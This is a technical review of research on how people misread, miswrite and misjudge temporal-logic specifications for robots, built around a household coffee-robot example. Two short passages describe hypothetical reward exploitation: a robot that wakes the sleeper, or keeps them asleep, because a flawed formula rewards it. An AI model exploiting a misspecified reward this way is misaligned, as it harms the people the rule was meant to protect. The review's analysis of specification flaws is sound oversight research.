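| Mistake | Formula | What the person takes it to mean | Trace | Does the formula hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed "always" | b IMPLIES w | Whenever the robot is in the bedroom, the person is awake | {}, {b}, {} | Yes |
| Assumed "eventually" | d | The coffee arrives at some step | {}, {d} | No |
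| Wrong step | ((NOT b) U w) AND F d | The robot stays out until the person wakes, and the coffee arrives then or later | {}, {d}, {w} | Yes |
| Wrong or extra temporal operator | (G (NOT b)) U w | The robot stays out until the person wakes | {}, {w}, {b, w} | No |
| "Until" read as exclusive | (NOT b) U w | The robot stays out until the person wakes, and is in the bedroom at that step | {}, {w}, {b, w} | Yes |
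| Strong until read as weak | (NOT b) U w | The robot stays out for as long as the person sleeps, even if they never wake | {}, {} | No |
| Other missing condition | F (d AND X (G (NOT d))) | The robot makes exactly one delivery | {d}, {}, {d}, {} | Yes |
| Wrong connective or proposition | G (b AND w) | Whenever the robot is in the bedroom, the person is awake | {}, {w}, {b, w} | No |

Leaving out "always" was the most common writing mistake. It appeared in 47 formulas in the second round, 7 in the third and 10 in the fourth, and at least once on every question. It could also cause the most harm in the flat. For example, someone who wants to keep the robot out whenever the person is asleep might write b IMPLIES w instead of G (b IMPLIES w). The shorter formula applies only to the first step, when the robot is on its charger, so it is satisfied whatever the robot does later. A shield built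 from it would never block the bedroom door.

Experts also made the mistake in the "exactly one delivery" formula, which requires a last delivery but allows any number before it. Four formulas from the researchers had this flaw, as did those of twelve students in the second round and three in the fourth. These people seem to expect "eventually" to refer to the first moment that fits. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper and in robotics talks.

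Some students also assumed that a light stays as it is unless the formula specifies a change. LTL has no such default. For example, a formula that only requires a person to be awake at the first step allows them to be awake or asleep at the second.

### Strong and weak until

Suppose the household writes the coffee task with strong until, as F d AND ((NOT b) U w). If the robot leaves the cup on the hall table and the person keeps sleeping, the trace is {}, {}, {d}, {}. This trace violates the formula because w never becomes true, but it would satisfy the formula if the household had used weak until.

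If the robot earns a reward of 1 for satisfying the formula and 0 otherwise, this faultless run earns 0 under strong until. A robot that could wake the sleeper would therefore have a reason to do so.

The person checking the formula may well not notice the difference between strong and weak until. About half of the students in the second round and 9 of the 11 in the fourth read strong until as weak when translating formulas into English, as did two of the researchers. On the second round's trace questions, the same mistake accounted for 29 wrong answers, nearly half of the total.

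The exclusive reading also comes from everyday speech. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues compare two sentences about robots in *Eventually, Understanding*, slides from a 2026 talk. One says that the robot stays in its dock until its battery is full, and the other that its motor is on until it reaches its destination. Most people would take the second to mean that the motor stops on arrival, but the formula "on U destination" allows it to keep running.

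English names for the operators don't necessarily help. From the second round on, students used a notation with "always", "eventually", "after" and "until" in place of G, F, X and U. Some wrote "Red after (not Red)", which in English means that the light is off and then on. In the notation, "after" means "at the next step" and applies only to what follows it. The software silently inserted an "and" at the space before "after" and accepted the result, "Red and after (not Red)", which requires the light to be on now and off at the next step. The researchers renamed the operator "next_state", and the maintainers of Alloy, the modelling language behind the notation, agreed to stop inserting "and" at ordinary spaces.

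### Finite traces and expert errors

A later study by Greenman and colleagues also covers LTLf, using five data sets collected over three years. Two come from students on a UK course about self-programming agents, who had just had lectures on both logics. A third comes from people who attended a 2023 symposium on finite-trace logics in AI, and possibly some of their colleagues. These three groups had to explain how LTLf differs from LTL. The other two data sets concern LTL and come from a US course on embedded systems, where students answered the first set of questions before any lecture on LTL, relying only on their textbook.

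| Group | People | Wrong on traces | Wrong on formula to English | Wrong on English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK students, 2023 | 22 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| UK students, 2024 | 18 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Symposium, 2023 | 24 | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| US students before the lecture, 2022 | 31 | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| US students after the lecture, 2022 | 24 | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The symposium group did worse than the UK students on all three tasks. This does not show that expertise is useless, because only eleven of the group claimed to know LTLf in particular, nobody explained it to them beforehand, and they had 15 minutes during a busy event, although many finished later. Still, people who research these logics got a third of their formulas wrong in a setting with just three coloured lights. The two US rows are also hard to compare, because the second set of questions was harder.

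The study adds six kinds of error to the catalogue. Two arise from the difference between finite and infinite traces:

- **Trace length.** Some people read w AND NOT (X b) as requiring a second step at which the robot is out of the bedroom. The one-step trace {w} satisfies it, because X b is false when there is no next step.
- **Last step.** Six answers offered F (G d) as an LTL formula for "d is true at the final step". An infinite trace has no final step. On the endless trace {}, {d}, {d}, … the formula holds, but the sentence it was meant to translate has no meaning there.

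The other four can occur in either logic:

- **An "always" that skips steps.** Two people wrote formulas like G (w AND X (NOT w)) for a proposition that alternates. The trace {w}, {}, {w}, {} alternates but fails, since G applies at every step and the second step would have to be both w and not w.
- **An unguarded beginning.** This is the "exactly one delivery" error again, now with a category of its own. Fourteen people made it on the equivalent question.
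- **"Until" as a cut between two parts.** Two answers from the symposium used the form (F d) U (F d) for "at least two deliveries". The trace {d}, {} satisfies it with one.
- **A "next" that spreads.** Eleven answers from the US students used the form G (NOT (X (X (X b)))) for "never in the bedroom three steps in a row". Three X's pick out a single step, three steps ahead. The trace {b}, {b}, {b}, {} therefore satisfies the formula despite the three steps in a row.

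None of the UK students or symposium participants made the last error, and Greenman and colleagues suggest that teaching may correct it easily.

### Ordinary language as a source of error

In *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, Gordon examined the wrong formulas from the last two rounds of the first study to see whether English itself could explain the mistakes. Twelve of the 25 student mistakes and 12 of the 15 expert mistakes fit a known feature of how English expresses time.

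Most of these involve habitual sentences, which describe something that happens repeatedly. "The door will open when you approach" can refer to one occasion or every occasion, and English often doesn't mark the difference. A writer who has a single occasion in mind leaves out the "always". The sleeper's "don't come in before I'm awake" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to this morning or every time they sleep.

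Other mistakes come from treating a logical AND as "and then", which is what "and" means in "I got on my horse and I rode into the sunset". AND carries no order. One researcher wrote (NOT red) U (red AND G (NOT red)) to specify a light that is on exactly once. This would be correct if AND meant "and then", but no trace can satisfy it as written, because the light would have to be on and off at the same step.

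The figures are suggestive, but Gordon alone assigned the labels and knew the correct answers while doing so. A linguistic explanation can also fit a mistake without being its cause, and Gordon grants that some mistakes may have been random slips. The two analyses overlap heavily. Of the 24 mistakes that Gordon links to language, 18 involve habitual sentences, and the original study had already labelled 17 of those 18 as a missing "always". Gordon's account does give a reason to expect the same mistakes from people who have never seen a formula, because they use the same English. When they type "don't come in before I'm awake" into a form or a chat window, the system still has to determine which rule they mean.

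### A tutor built on the catalogue

*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes the LTL Tutor, a free website that turns the catalogue into exercises. Learners pick the formula that matches an English sentence or decide which traces satisfy a formula.

The software randomly generates a correct formula with at most four propositions, then creates wrong options by applying rules that each correspond to one misconception. If the correct answer were G (b IMPLIES w), deleting the G would give b IMPLIES w, which a learner might choose if they assumed that "always" didn't need to be written. Changing G to F would give F (b IMPLIES w), which is true if the robot spends even one step outside the bedroom. A learner's wrong choice therefore suggests a likely misconception. Wrong options made by arbitrary changes, such as swapping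 the two sides of the implication, would be much less informative.

The tutor keeps a running estimate of which misconceptions each learner has, giving more weight to recent mistakes. A learner who keeps missing "always" gets more formulas containing G. After each wrong answer, the learner sees a concrete trace or a comparison of the two formulas. After at least five, the tutor also describes the learner's most likely misconception in general terms and explains why it is wrong.

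By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them incorrectly. The most common mistake, at 29% of errors, was assuming an unstated "always". This fits the earlier studies, though the shares also depend on which wrong options the tutor offers. The tutor's English can also cause mistakes. It translates unusual formulas piece by piece, and one came out as "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds". Prasad and colleagues themselves call such phrasing confusing.

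There is little evidence that the tutor improves understanding. The 2025 paper describes its design and use but doesn't test whether people learn. In the 2026 talk, Prasad and colleagues examine this with a statistical model that relates the chance of a correct answer to the number of questions a learner has answered, allowing for differences between learners and between formulas. Such a model can detect improvement with practice, but without a comparison group it can't show that exercises based on misconceptions work better than ordinary ones. Multiple-choice answers also don't show whether anyone has become better at writing formulas.

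### People who have never studied logic

Nearly everyone in these studies had encountered logic before. Even the US students who had not yet had a lecture on LTL were taking a university course on embedded systems and had a textbook chapter to read. They were given just two writing questions, which deliberately avoided "until", and got two thirds of their formulas wrong. End users without that preparation would probably do worse at writing formulas, but none of these studies measured this.

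Crowdworkers are somewhat closer to end users. Prasad, Austen and colleagues recruited 50 of them for *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, without requiring knowledge of LTL. The workers judged whether example traces matched an English sentence, without ever seeing a formula, and software used their answers to eliminate candidate formulas. This process arrived at the right formula in 56% of cases. On the same three sentences, the trained participants in the two earlier studies had written a correct formula 43% and 44% of the time.

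The comparison favours the crowdworkers because their candidates always included the correct formula, while the trained participants wrote theirs from scratch. The difference was clear only for the "exactly once" sentence. The study screened out anyone without programming experience or some familiarity with Boolean logic (reasoning with AND, OR and NOT), so the person in the bedroom might not have qualified.

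The setting may matter as much as the training. Participants translated other people's sentences about lights or a toy locomotive. They had no use for the resulting formulas and usually had no software to show them what the formulas allowed. Someone writing a rule for their own bedroom knows what they want and might notice a bad consequence sooner. Greenman and colleagues see a need for studies of people using real tools, but they warn that a tool won't catch an error that appears in both the formula and the system it checks.

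## Whether people can judge if a specification is right

Someone who can translate a formula and match it to a trace may still approve a rule they will regret. Before the coffee robot starts work, the person in the bedroom needs to know whether the rule allows anything they would object to. Engineers call this judgement validation, as distinct from verification, which establishes that the robot obeys the rule. Software can do much of the verification, but it can't decide whether the rule is the one the household wanted.

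### Reading, matching and judging

People can understand a specification in at least three senses, and the research literature often runs them together.

Reading a formula means correctly translating it into an ordinary sentence. For example, F d AND ((NOT b) W w) means "the coffee arrives, and the robot stays out of the bedroom at least until the person is awake."

Matching means deciding whether one particular trace satisfies the formula, as {w}, {}, {b}, {b, d} does.

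Judging a specification means deciding whether every trace that satisfies the formula is acceptable. If the sleeper minds a visit after dozing off again, the trace above is a reason to reject the formula. But the sleeper has to think of that trace, which a matching task would have provided.

If T is the set of traces that satisfy the formula and A is the set of traces the person would accept, then the formula is right only if every trace in T is also in A. T also mustn't be empty, because the robot can't obey a formula that no trace satisfies. A person can refute the formula by finding one trace in T that is outside A, but can't prove it right with any number of good examples. A complete list of A would make this checking unnecessary, but it exists only in the person's head, if at all.

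T gets big quickly. Three propositions allow 8⁵ = 32,768 traces of five steps, and 21,173 of them satisfy the coffee formula. In 13,640 of those, the robot is in the bedroom at some step while the person is asleep. Many of these could never happen in a real flat, because robots can't jump instantly between rooms and people don't wake and fall asleep every other minute. But someone could read the formula correctly, judge correctly whether a dozen ordinary mornings satisfy it, and never see any of the 13,640.

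The studies of LTL mistakes tested reading, writing and matching. They didn't test judging.

### The argument for interpretability

Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019), in *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*, trained two robots to grill, assemble and serve hot dogs. They wrote the tasks and safety rules in a temporal logic and derived the rewards from an automaton. They consider the language easy to interpret from the start because it is "very similar to plain English". They also expect interpretable rewards to bring a robot's objective closer to what people intend, so that the robot would have fewer faulty rewards to exploit.

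The specification for their serving task is easy to follow when put into words. The robot must eventually serve, but not until it has detected a hot dog and a customer. However, it has the same gap as the coffee rule, because it still allows the robot to serve if the customer leaves after being detected.

Researchers rarely spell out why a formula should be interpretable. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, suggest what the unstated argument probably is. It goes roughly like this:

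1. Every symbol in the specification stands for something meaningful.
2. The specification is small enough for a person to look through.
3. Therefore a person who looks through it can tell what the system may do.

A deep neural network fails at the first step because its millions of parameters have no such meanings. So the argument rests on a real difference between the two, but how much it proves is still in question.

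The first step is true of the logic, but a reader has to know the meanings, and the error catalogue shows how often trained people get them wrong. Readers also need to understand more than the symbols. *Formal Specification Comprehension* (Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, 2014) tested 25 students, without time pressure, near the end of a course on Z, a mathematical language for specifying software. They answered 89% of the questions about symbols correctly and 79% of those about implications. They scored 83% on single implications, but 66% when one implication was inside another. They scored 63% on operations whose description was incomplete, such as an "Add" operation whose precondition didn't cover every situation.

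Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer conclude that their students knew Z well enough, which is probably true for reading it. But the students' scores drop as the questions move from what a symbol means to what the specification implies and what its author left out. A sleeper checking the coffee rule is mostly looking for such omissions.

Specifications in the literature vary in length. Siu, Leahy and Mann, whose experiment is described below, quote one formula that a program learned from data. Part of it requires z to stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. This requirement is short, and z presumably means something, but it is hard to say what a reader should conclude from it. They also quote part of an LTL specification for a robot's search game, and that part alone fills several lines.

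The final step of the argument, the conclusion, is the weakest. A short formula can allow an enormous number of behaviours, as the coffee formula does. Whether people can still see what matters in that set is an empirical question that hardly anyone asked for a long time.

### Twenty-five papers and no tests

For *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann searched Web of Science for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic that also used the word "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". The search returned 38 papers, 25 of which claimed in some form that people can interpret formal specifications.

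Three of the 25 papers cited social-science research to support their approach, but none built that research into its algorithm. None had anyone other than its authors try to interpret the specifications it produced.

The search used one database and one search string, so it may have missed papers that ran such tests. The untested claims may also be true. Still, none of the 25 papers tested this property, which is striking because many of them gave it as a reason for using logic.

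Two papers published since the audit still propose methods that depend on human judgment without testing them with people. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) describes its learned STL formulas as human-readable specifications that network operators can validate, based on experiments that measured accuracy and formula complexity. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method in which a teacher labels traces and answers questions in ordinary language, but leaves a study with human users to future work.

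### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then ran the missing experiment with 62 adults. They recruited most of them from a pool of volunteers from the general public, and also emailed formal-methods research groups to get some experts. Participants learned the rules of a simple capture-the-flag game on a grid, read an explanation of STL notation and did practice questions with feedback.

Each participant then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. A case consisted of a map and a specification for the blue team's movements. To win, a blue agent had to reach a flag and carry it home while avoiding any red agents, which never moved. The participant chose one of three answers:

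- valid: every plan that satisfies the specification wins;
- invalid, because no plan can satisfy it;
- invalid, because some plan satisfies it and loses.

This is judging in the sense above, with T as the plans that satisfy the specification and A as the plans that win. Participants earned $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the top score, so they had some reason to try.

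Participants got 45% right on average, or 13.6 cases out of 30, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking one of the three answers at random would score about 33%. But half of the cases were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

That comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because someone who always clicks "valid" approves every losing specification. Which cases people got wrong matters more. They were right significantly more often than wrong on valid specifications, but wrong significantly more often than right on specifications that allowed blue to lose. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. In the example of the flat, the rule that lets the robot in during a second sleep is the kind of rule that people would mistakenly approve.

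Siu and colleagues suspect that people lean this way because many participants looked for one winning plan, found it and stopped. They also point to older psychological findings that people take longer to process negative information and prefer to avoid the effort. Both explanations fit the data, but the experiment didn't test either.

They found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the trace questions from the first LTL study by Greenman and colleagues. People did better on these questions overall, but they had more trouble when the trace did not satisfy the formula. In one of the three rounds, correct answers about such traces did not significantly outnumber wrong ones. The two tasks are only loosely comparable, because rejecting a trace requires checking just that trace, whereas rejecting a specification requires searching for a bad plan.

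### Plain text did not help much

Participants saw the specifications as raw STL, as indented English text, and as a decision tree. Suppose the household wants coffee within 40 minutes and wants the robot to stay at least a metre from the bedroom door for the first 30. In STL this might be F[0,40] (delivered = 1) AND G[0,30] (distance ≥ 1). The text version would state each requirement in words on its own line. The tree would branch on whether the robot kept its distance, then on whether the coffee came in time, and end in a verdict.

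The format made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants made about 1,860 judgements, 30 each, so a big advantage for plain text would probably have shown up, but a small one might not have.

This result suggests that translating formulas into natural language, a common defence of formal methods, may not help people judge whether a specification is right. Participants tended to prefer the text, and several said that it helped to have the symbols spelled out. But the coffee rule just above lets the robot drive into the bedroom at minute 31 whether or not anyone is awake, and this is as hard to notice in English as in the formula. To notice it in either version, the reader has to ask what happens at minute 31.

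Preferences are therefore weak evidence of understanding. *SpecSyn* (2026) describes a study in which 17 graduate students trained in a specification language for C programs rated how much generated specifications helped users understand a program. The ratings were good, but they don't show whether any of the students would have noticed a bad specification.

Longer or more deeply nested specifications didn't produce significantly more errors either. Length may still matter, though, because there was a slight trend toward more errors and the specifications were all fairly small, at 17 to 49 symbols.

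### Experts were surer than they were right

Familiarity with formal methods was a significant predictor of accuracy, but its correlation with participants' scores was modest (0.28), and scores varied a good deal among participants familiar with these methods.

Participants also rated how sure they were of each answer, and these results are more worrying. Those unfamiliar with formal methods were slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 who counted as familiar were very confident throughout, with no significant difference between their right and wrong answers. A household therefore couldn't tell whether an expert was right by asking how sure the expert was.

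Thirteen people is a small group, and they rated their own familiarity, though the researchers lowered a rating when a participant's explanation showed a misunderstanding. The result is weak evidence about experts in general, but it does mean that an expert's confidence needs separate evidence to support it.

Earlier work on the formal notation Z suggests the same. In *Seven lesser known myths of formal methods*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1996) set out to test whether the reasoning errors psychologists had found with natural language also occur with formal notation. According to Siu and colleagues, Vinter's experiments showed that trained computer scientists often relied on everyday habits of reasoning, and that years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training.

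### Making people show their work

If people stop after finding one good plan, perhaps an interface should make them look further. Hurley and colleagues, including Siu, tried this in the 2024 study. They borrowed from active learning in education, where students work with the material instead of only reading it.

In their simpler game, a blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. The specifications were longer, at 43 to 97 symbols. Each participant judged ten cases and could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

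The study had three groups. The control group only answered whether the specification was valid. The other two groups first had to draw paths on the map that satisfied the specification: three winning paths before they could answer "valid", or one losing path before they could answer "invalid". In one of these groups, software checked each path and rejected any that broke the specification. The other group got no such feedback.

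| Condition | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 13 points | 20 |
| Drawing paths, no feedback | 66% | 16 points | 36 |
| Drawing paths, with feedback | 67% | 16 points | 40 |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing. The differences between them were not significant, even though drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent.

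That null result comes from an experiment too small to rule out a useful benefit. Of the 55 participants, the researchers excluded four who did the task while thinking aloud and eight who gave up, which left 13 to 15 people per condition. A rough calculation from the reported figures puts the benefit of drawing paths with feedback at 5 points, give or take 11. The true effect could therefore be slightly negative, or it could be an improvement of 15 points, which would be useful to a household. An experiment of this size would reliably detect only effects of about 15 points or more. The result does show that one session of the exercise doesn't fix the problem, since even 15 extra points would leave almost a quarter of the answers wrong.

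The paths that people drew are more informative than the averages. Without feedback, 34% of the paths didn't satisfy the specification, although the instructions said they had to. With feedback, the software rejected 108 of 506 paths. So a fair number of participants had trouble matching a path to the specification, before they had to judge whether the specification was right.

But people who drew paths that satisfied a specification weren't always better at judging whether it was valid. When the specification was valid, people who answered correctly were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it, but when it was invalid, such paths were more common among people who answered wrongly. This makes sense, because someone who draws three proper winning paths for a faulty specification has completed the task without learning anything about the losing paths. The exercise may even have kept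 their attention on the wrong part of T.

One participant took a better approach, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get tagged, then looking for ways the rules would let it. The sleeper should check the coffee robot's rule the same way, by supposing that the robot wants to wake them at the worst possible moment and asking what in the rule would stop it. Hurley and colleagues wonder whether lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who look for loopholes professionally, would do better than formal-methods experts. The idea is appealing and testable, but they haven't tested it.

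Two of the earlier findings did not replicate in the 2024 data. Neither familiarity with formal methods nor the specification's actual validity made a significant difference to accuracy. The familiarity result means little because only seven participants rated themselves as more than moderately familiar with formal methods. The absence of affirmation bias is harder to dismiss, although the study had much less data to detect it, with ten cases per person.

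### Why 65% is not an improvement on 45%

Overall accuracy in 2024 was 65%, but comparing it with the 2023 average can't show that people got better. Guessing would score 33% on average with the three answers offered in 2023 and 50% with the two offered in 2024. Participants who recognized that a specification was faulty but picked the wrong fault got no credit in 2023, whereas recognizing the problem would have been enough for full marks in 2024. The games, specifications and training also differed, and the 2024 figures leave out people who gave up.

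In all the studies, people judged specifications too poorly to be relied on as a safety check. If the household's only protection against a bad rule is someone reading and approving it, a reader who is right two times out of three in a grid game with motionless opponents doesn't offer much protection.

### Programmers and generated assertions

No direct replication of either STL experiment seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest study is from software engineering. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a postcondition (a logical statement about what the function returns) written by a language model. The programmers judged whether each postcondition was correct.

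The programmers recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Experience made no detectable difference. In the most extreme example, the function returns the elements that two lists have in common, without duplicates. The faulty postcondition looks plausible but keeps duplicates from the first list, so it rejects some correct results. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error.

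This is imperfect confirmation of the affirmation bias, because "incorrect" here means that the postcondition rejects some correct behaviour, whereas the dangerous specifications in capture the flag allowed bad behaviour. In the coffee robot example, the programmers' task resembles noticing that strong until rejects a faultless run when the person keeps sleeping, and the flag task resembles noticing the second sleep. People seem to lean towards approval in both tasks, so the tendency looks fairly general, but the two errors have different consequences.

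Plain-language comments explaining the postcondition did not help overall, which fits the result for text in the STL experiment. Programmers who saw comments that left out part of the postcondition were less accurate than those who saw exact comments, and more confident than those who saw no comments. A plain-language summary of a robot's rule that leaves out a clause could therefore be worse than no summary.

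Kaufman and colleagues also had ten programmers think aloud while they judged postconditions. When the programmers judged one to be wrong, they usually worked through an input on which it failed, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. Few looked for errors in a postcondition that seemed correct.

Suppose people judged household rules exactly as well as these programmers judged postconditions, and 20 of every 100 proposed rules were bad. A reviewer would approve 59 of the 80 good rules and 10 of the 20 bad ones. The review would help only slightly, because about 15% of the approved rules would still be bad, compared with 20% of the proposed rules, and the reviewer would have rejected 21 good ones.

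*Viverra* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a system that attaches verified facts to C programs. Crowdworkers answered ten multiple-choice questions about what programs do, some with the facts written next to the code in ordinary language and some without. Accuracy was higher with the facts on eight of the ten questions, so statements derived from formal logic can help people understand a program. But each question concerned a single fact that was on the page and known to be true, and participants did not have to decide whether a set of facts was the right one.

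### Brief training and strange tasks

Defenders of formal specifications have several fair replies, and the researchers concede most of them.

The participants had little training. They were introduced to STL and a new game in the same session and then had to reason about both. Educational studies that find strong benefits from active learning often run for a semester or longer. People can also do well with a simpler notation. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants with no training in logic were good at reading and writing restricted queries. Months of practice with a small language might produce very different results from an hour with STL. This reply is plausible, but accepting it means giving up the claim that specifications are interpretable as they stand. Months of practice is also a lot to expect of someone who only wants an agent to do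 a simple task, such as making coffee.

The experts weren't doing their usual job. Formal-methods researchers write specifications and build tools that check systems against them, but they seldom search by hand for a plan that satisfies a formula and loses a game. In practice they would use a solver, which could settle these cases automatically because "blue wins" is easy to formalise. The 2023 results are therefore not a good measure of their competence. A solver wouldn't answer the household's question, though, because it can't take "nothing I'd object to" as input.

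The artificial setting could also skew the results in either direction. The person in the bedroom knows the flat, knows when they tend to doze off again, and will live with the outcome, which should help them recognise a bad morning once they think of it. But real homes are more complicated than a small grid, and people's wishes are vaguer than "reach the goal within 30 steps". Hurley and colleagues expect people to do worse on harder tasks. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

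### Compared with what?

The most important reply is that 45% or 65% means little without a comparison to an alternative. If people can't judge a specification, perhaps they can't judge a reward function either, and logic might still be the better choice.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world, where an agent has to keep itself fed but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The practitioners saw a domain expert's ranking of 12 example runs and had to pick the reward function that better fitted the expert's preferences. When they had only the reward functions to compare, they picked the one that trained the better agent in 65% of cases. Six of the 11 did no better than chance. One wrote that "it is very hard to just look at the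 reward function and guess".

These were specialists looking at a tiny problem, so numerical rewards are clearly not very transparent. Practitioners did much better when they saw a score measuring how well each reward function agreed with the expert's ranking. They chose the better reward function 93% of the time with the score, and 95% with a chart added. For example, suppose a car can drive safely, stay parked, crash, or take a gamble with a 90% chance of driving safely and a 10% chance of crashing. A reward function that gives 10 for driving safely, 0 for parking and −50 for crashing values the gamble at 4, which ranks it above parking. The expert prefers parking. The two rankings agree on five of the six possible pairs and disagree on one, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

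This 65% is not equivalent to the 65% from the STL game. Choosing the better of two options is a different task from deciding whether one option is free of faults. This study also had only 11 participants and, most importantly, none of them saw a temporal logic formula. None of these studies ran the experiment needed to settle the question, which would give the same people the same task and intentions and have some of them judge a formula and others a reward function.

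Prasad and colleagues ran the closest thing to a fair comparison between formulas and examples. They compared showing people the candidate expressions with their own method, in which people rate concrete scenarios and never see a formula. Rating scenarios worked significantly better across the three languages they tried, including LTL. It also helped people notice when none of the candidates was right.

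Hurley and colleagues make a related suggestion for STL, that software could use the robustness score to generate runs that only just satisfy the specification and show them to the user. For the 30-minute rule, one such run might have the robot waiting exactly a metre from the bedroom door at minute 30, with the coffee still on board and the person still asleep. Seeing this run would help the user think about what happens at minute 31.

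## Patterns, structured natural language and higher-level specification languages

Someone who can't write a formula might still be able to choose one, so several tools let users pick from a few high-level building blocks, such as "never", "before" or "reach", and say which propositions they apply to. A compiler with fixed rules then produces the formula or state machine. The same choices therefore always give the same output, which is not true of tools that accept free-form language.

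A menu limits what users can specify. One with eight kinds of rule and five time spans has forty entries, whereas LTL has infinitely many formulas. A user whose rule isn't on the menu has to settle for something close or find someone who knows the logic. The menu prevents mistakes such as a misplaced parenthesis or a forgotten G, but users can still choose the wrong entry.

### Patterns and scopes

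In the late 1990s, Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett compiled the best-known catalogue of specification templates from recurring forms in specifications written for verification tools. Each template combines a pattern, which states what must or must not happen, with a scope, which states when. The main patterns are absence (P is never true), universality (P is always true), existence (P is true at some step), precedence (P happens only if S has happened first) and response (S follows P). The five scopes are the whole run, before R, after Q, between Q and R, and after Q until R.

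A few patterns can cover most specifications. *Formalization and Verification of Property Specification Patterns* (Bryndin, 2010) works through 17 combinations of pattern and scope, which account for 89% of the 555 specifications in a survey by Dwyer's group. Those specifications were engineers' rules for software, though, and household rules may be different.

Templates also save a lot of work on formulas that few people would get right by hand. For example, in Dwyer's online table, *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, the formula for "P happens at most twice before R" has five nested "until" operators.

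### Four ways to compile "before"

The sentence "before the person is awake, never be in the bedroom" seems to fit the menu perfectly. "Never" selects absence, with b as P. "Before the person is awake" selects the scope "before R", with w as R. The table's template is F R IMPLIES ((NOT P) U R), so the compiler returns

F w IMPLIES ((NOT b) U w)

If the person wakes at some step, the robot must have stayed out until then. But if the person never wakes, F w is false, so the implication is true whatever the robot does. For example, the trace {}, {b}, {b} satisfies the formula even though the robot is at the bedside while the person sleeps. The coffee formula's (NOT b) W w rejects that trace. The propositions b and w allow 1,024 traces of five steps, and the two formulas disagree only on the 31 in which the person never wakes and the robot comes in.

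The template works as its makers intended. Their definition treats a scope as optional, so a specification counts as true if the event that ends the scope never occurs, and Bryndin proved that the formula matches this definition. The list of templates also includes the rule that keeps the robot out, under the name "w precedes b". The sleeper could plausibly choose any of four templates from the list.

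| Menu entry | Formula | If the person never wakes | If the person dozes off again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of b before w | F w IMPLIES ((NOT b) U w) | The robot may enter | The robot may enter |
| w precedes b | (NOT b) W w | The robot stays out | The robot may enter |
| Absence of b between "asleep" and w | G ((NOT w AND F w) IMPLIES ((NOT b) U w)) | The robot may enter | The robot stays out, but only if the person wakes again |
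| Absence of b after "asleep" until w | G (NOT w IMPLIES ((NOT b) W w)) | The robot stays out | The robot stays out |

The last formula is a long way of writing G (b IMPLIES w), the rule that closes the gap for a second sleep.

The way the robot uses the formula affects how much the choice between the first two rows matters. A shield that plans for the worst case would block the door under both, because a sleeping person might wake at the next step and turn an earlier visit into a violation. If the formula instead defines a reward, the robot maximizes its average reward. Suppose the person sleeps past the end of the episode on nine mornings out of ten. A robot that cuts through the bedroom then breaks the first rule on only one morning in ten, and once inside, it also has an incentive to keep the person asleep.

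Bryndin found that some of the catalogue's entries are inconsistent with each other. For example, if the person is already awake at the first step, there is no time "before" waking, so "absence before w" accepts every run, while "existence before w" rejects every run. Bryndin saw no reasonable argument against either treatment and supplied formulas for both.

Tools can also get a template wrong, and then everyone who uses it gets the wrong formula. fortiss' *Incorrect LTL Property Generation for Universality and Absence Before Patterns* (2019) reports a bug in the German research institute's modelling tool. For "absence before", the tool generated F P where it should have generated F R. With the sleeper's propositions, that gives F b IMPLIES ((NOT b) U w), which happens to be equivalent to (NOT b) W w, so the faulty formula would have kept the robot out. The same error does matter in "universality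 before". For "the door is closed before the person is awake", the tool produced a formula that holds even if the door is never closed.

### Evidence about people choosing patterns

According to *Events in Property Patterns*, which extends the catalogue, the patterns enable non-experts to read and write formal specifications. But a 2003 experiment suggests that choosing the right entry can be difficult even for people with a background in computing. Mondragon and Salamah describe the experiment in *Supporting Documentation for the 2003 SPS-Prospec Experiment*. Students, researchers and instructors from three computer science departments took a 30-minute tutorial and then classified ten English sentences by pattern and scope. They used the catalogue's website for five sentences and Prospec, a tool that guides the choice with questions and diagrams, for the other five.

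Three of the sentences contain the word "before", including "A list shall remove all its elements before it can be deleted", but the answer key doesn't use the "before" scope for any of them. For the list, it gives absence of deletion after the list is non-empty until it is empty. In the flat, this matches the last row of the table, where the robot stays out during every sleep. Six participants chose the "before" scope for the list, combined with precedence. The researchers disregarded those answers because that combination needs three different propositions and the sentence contains only two.

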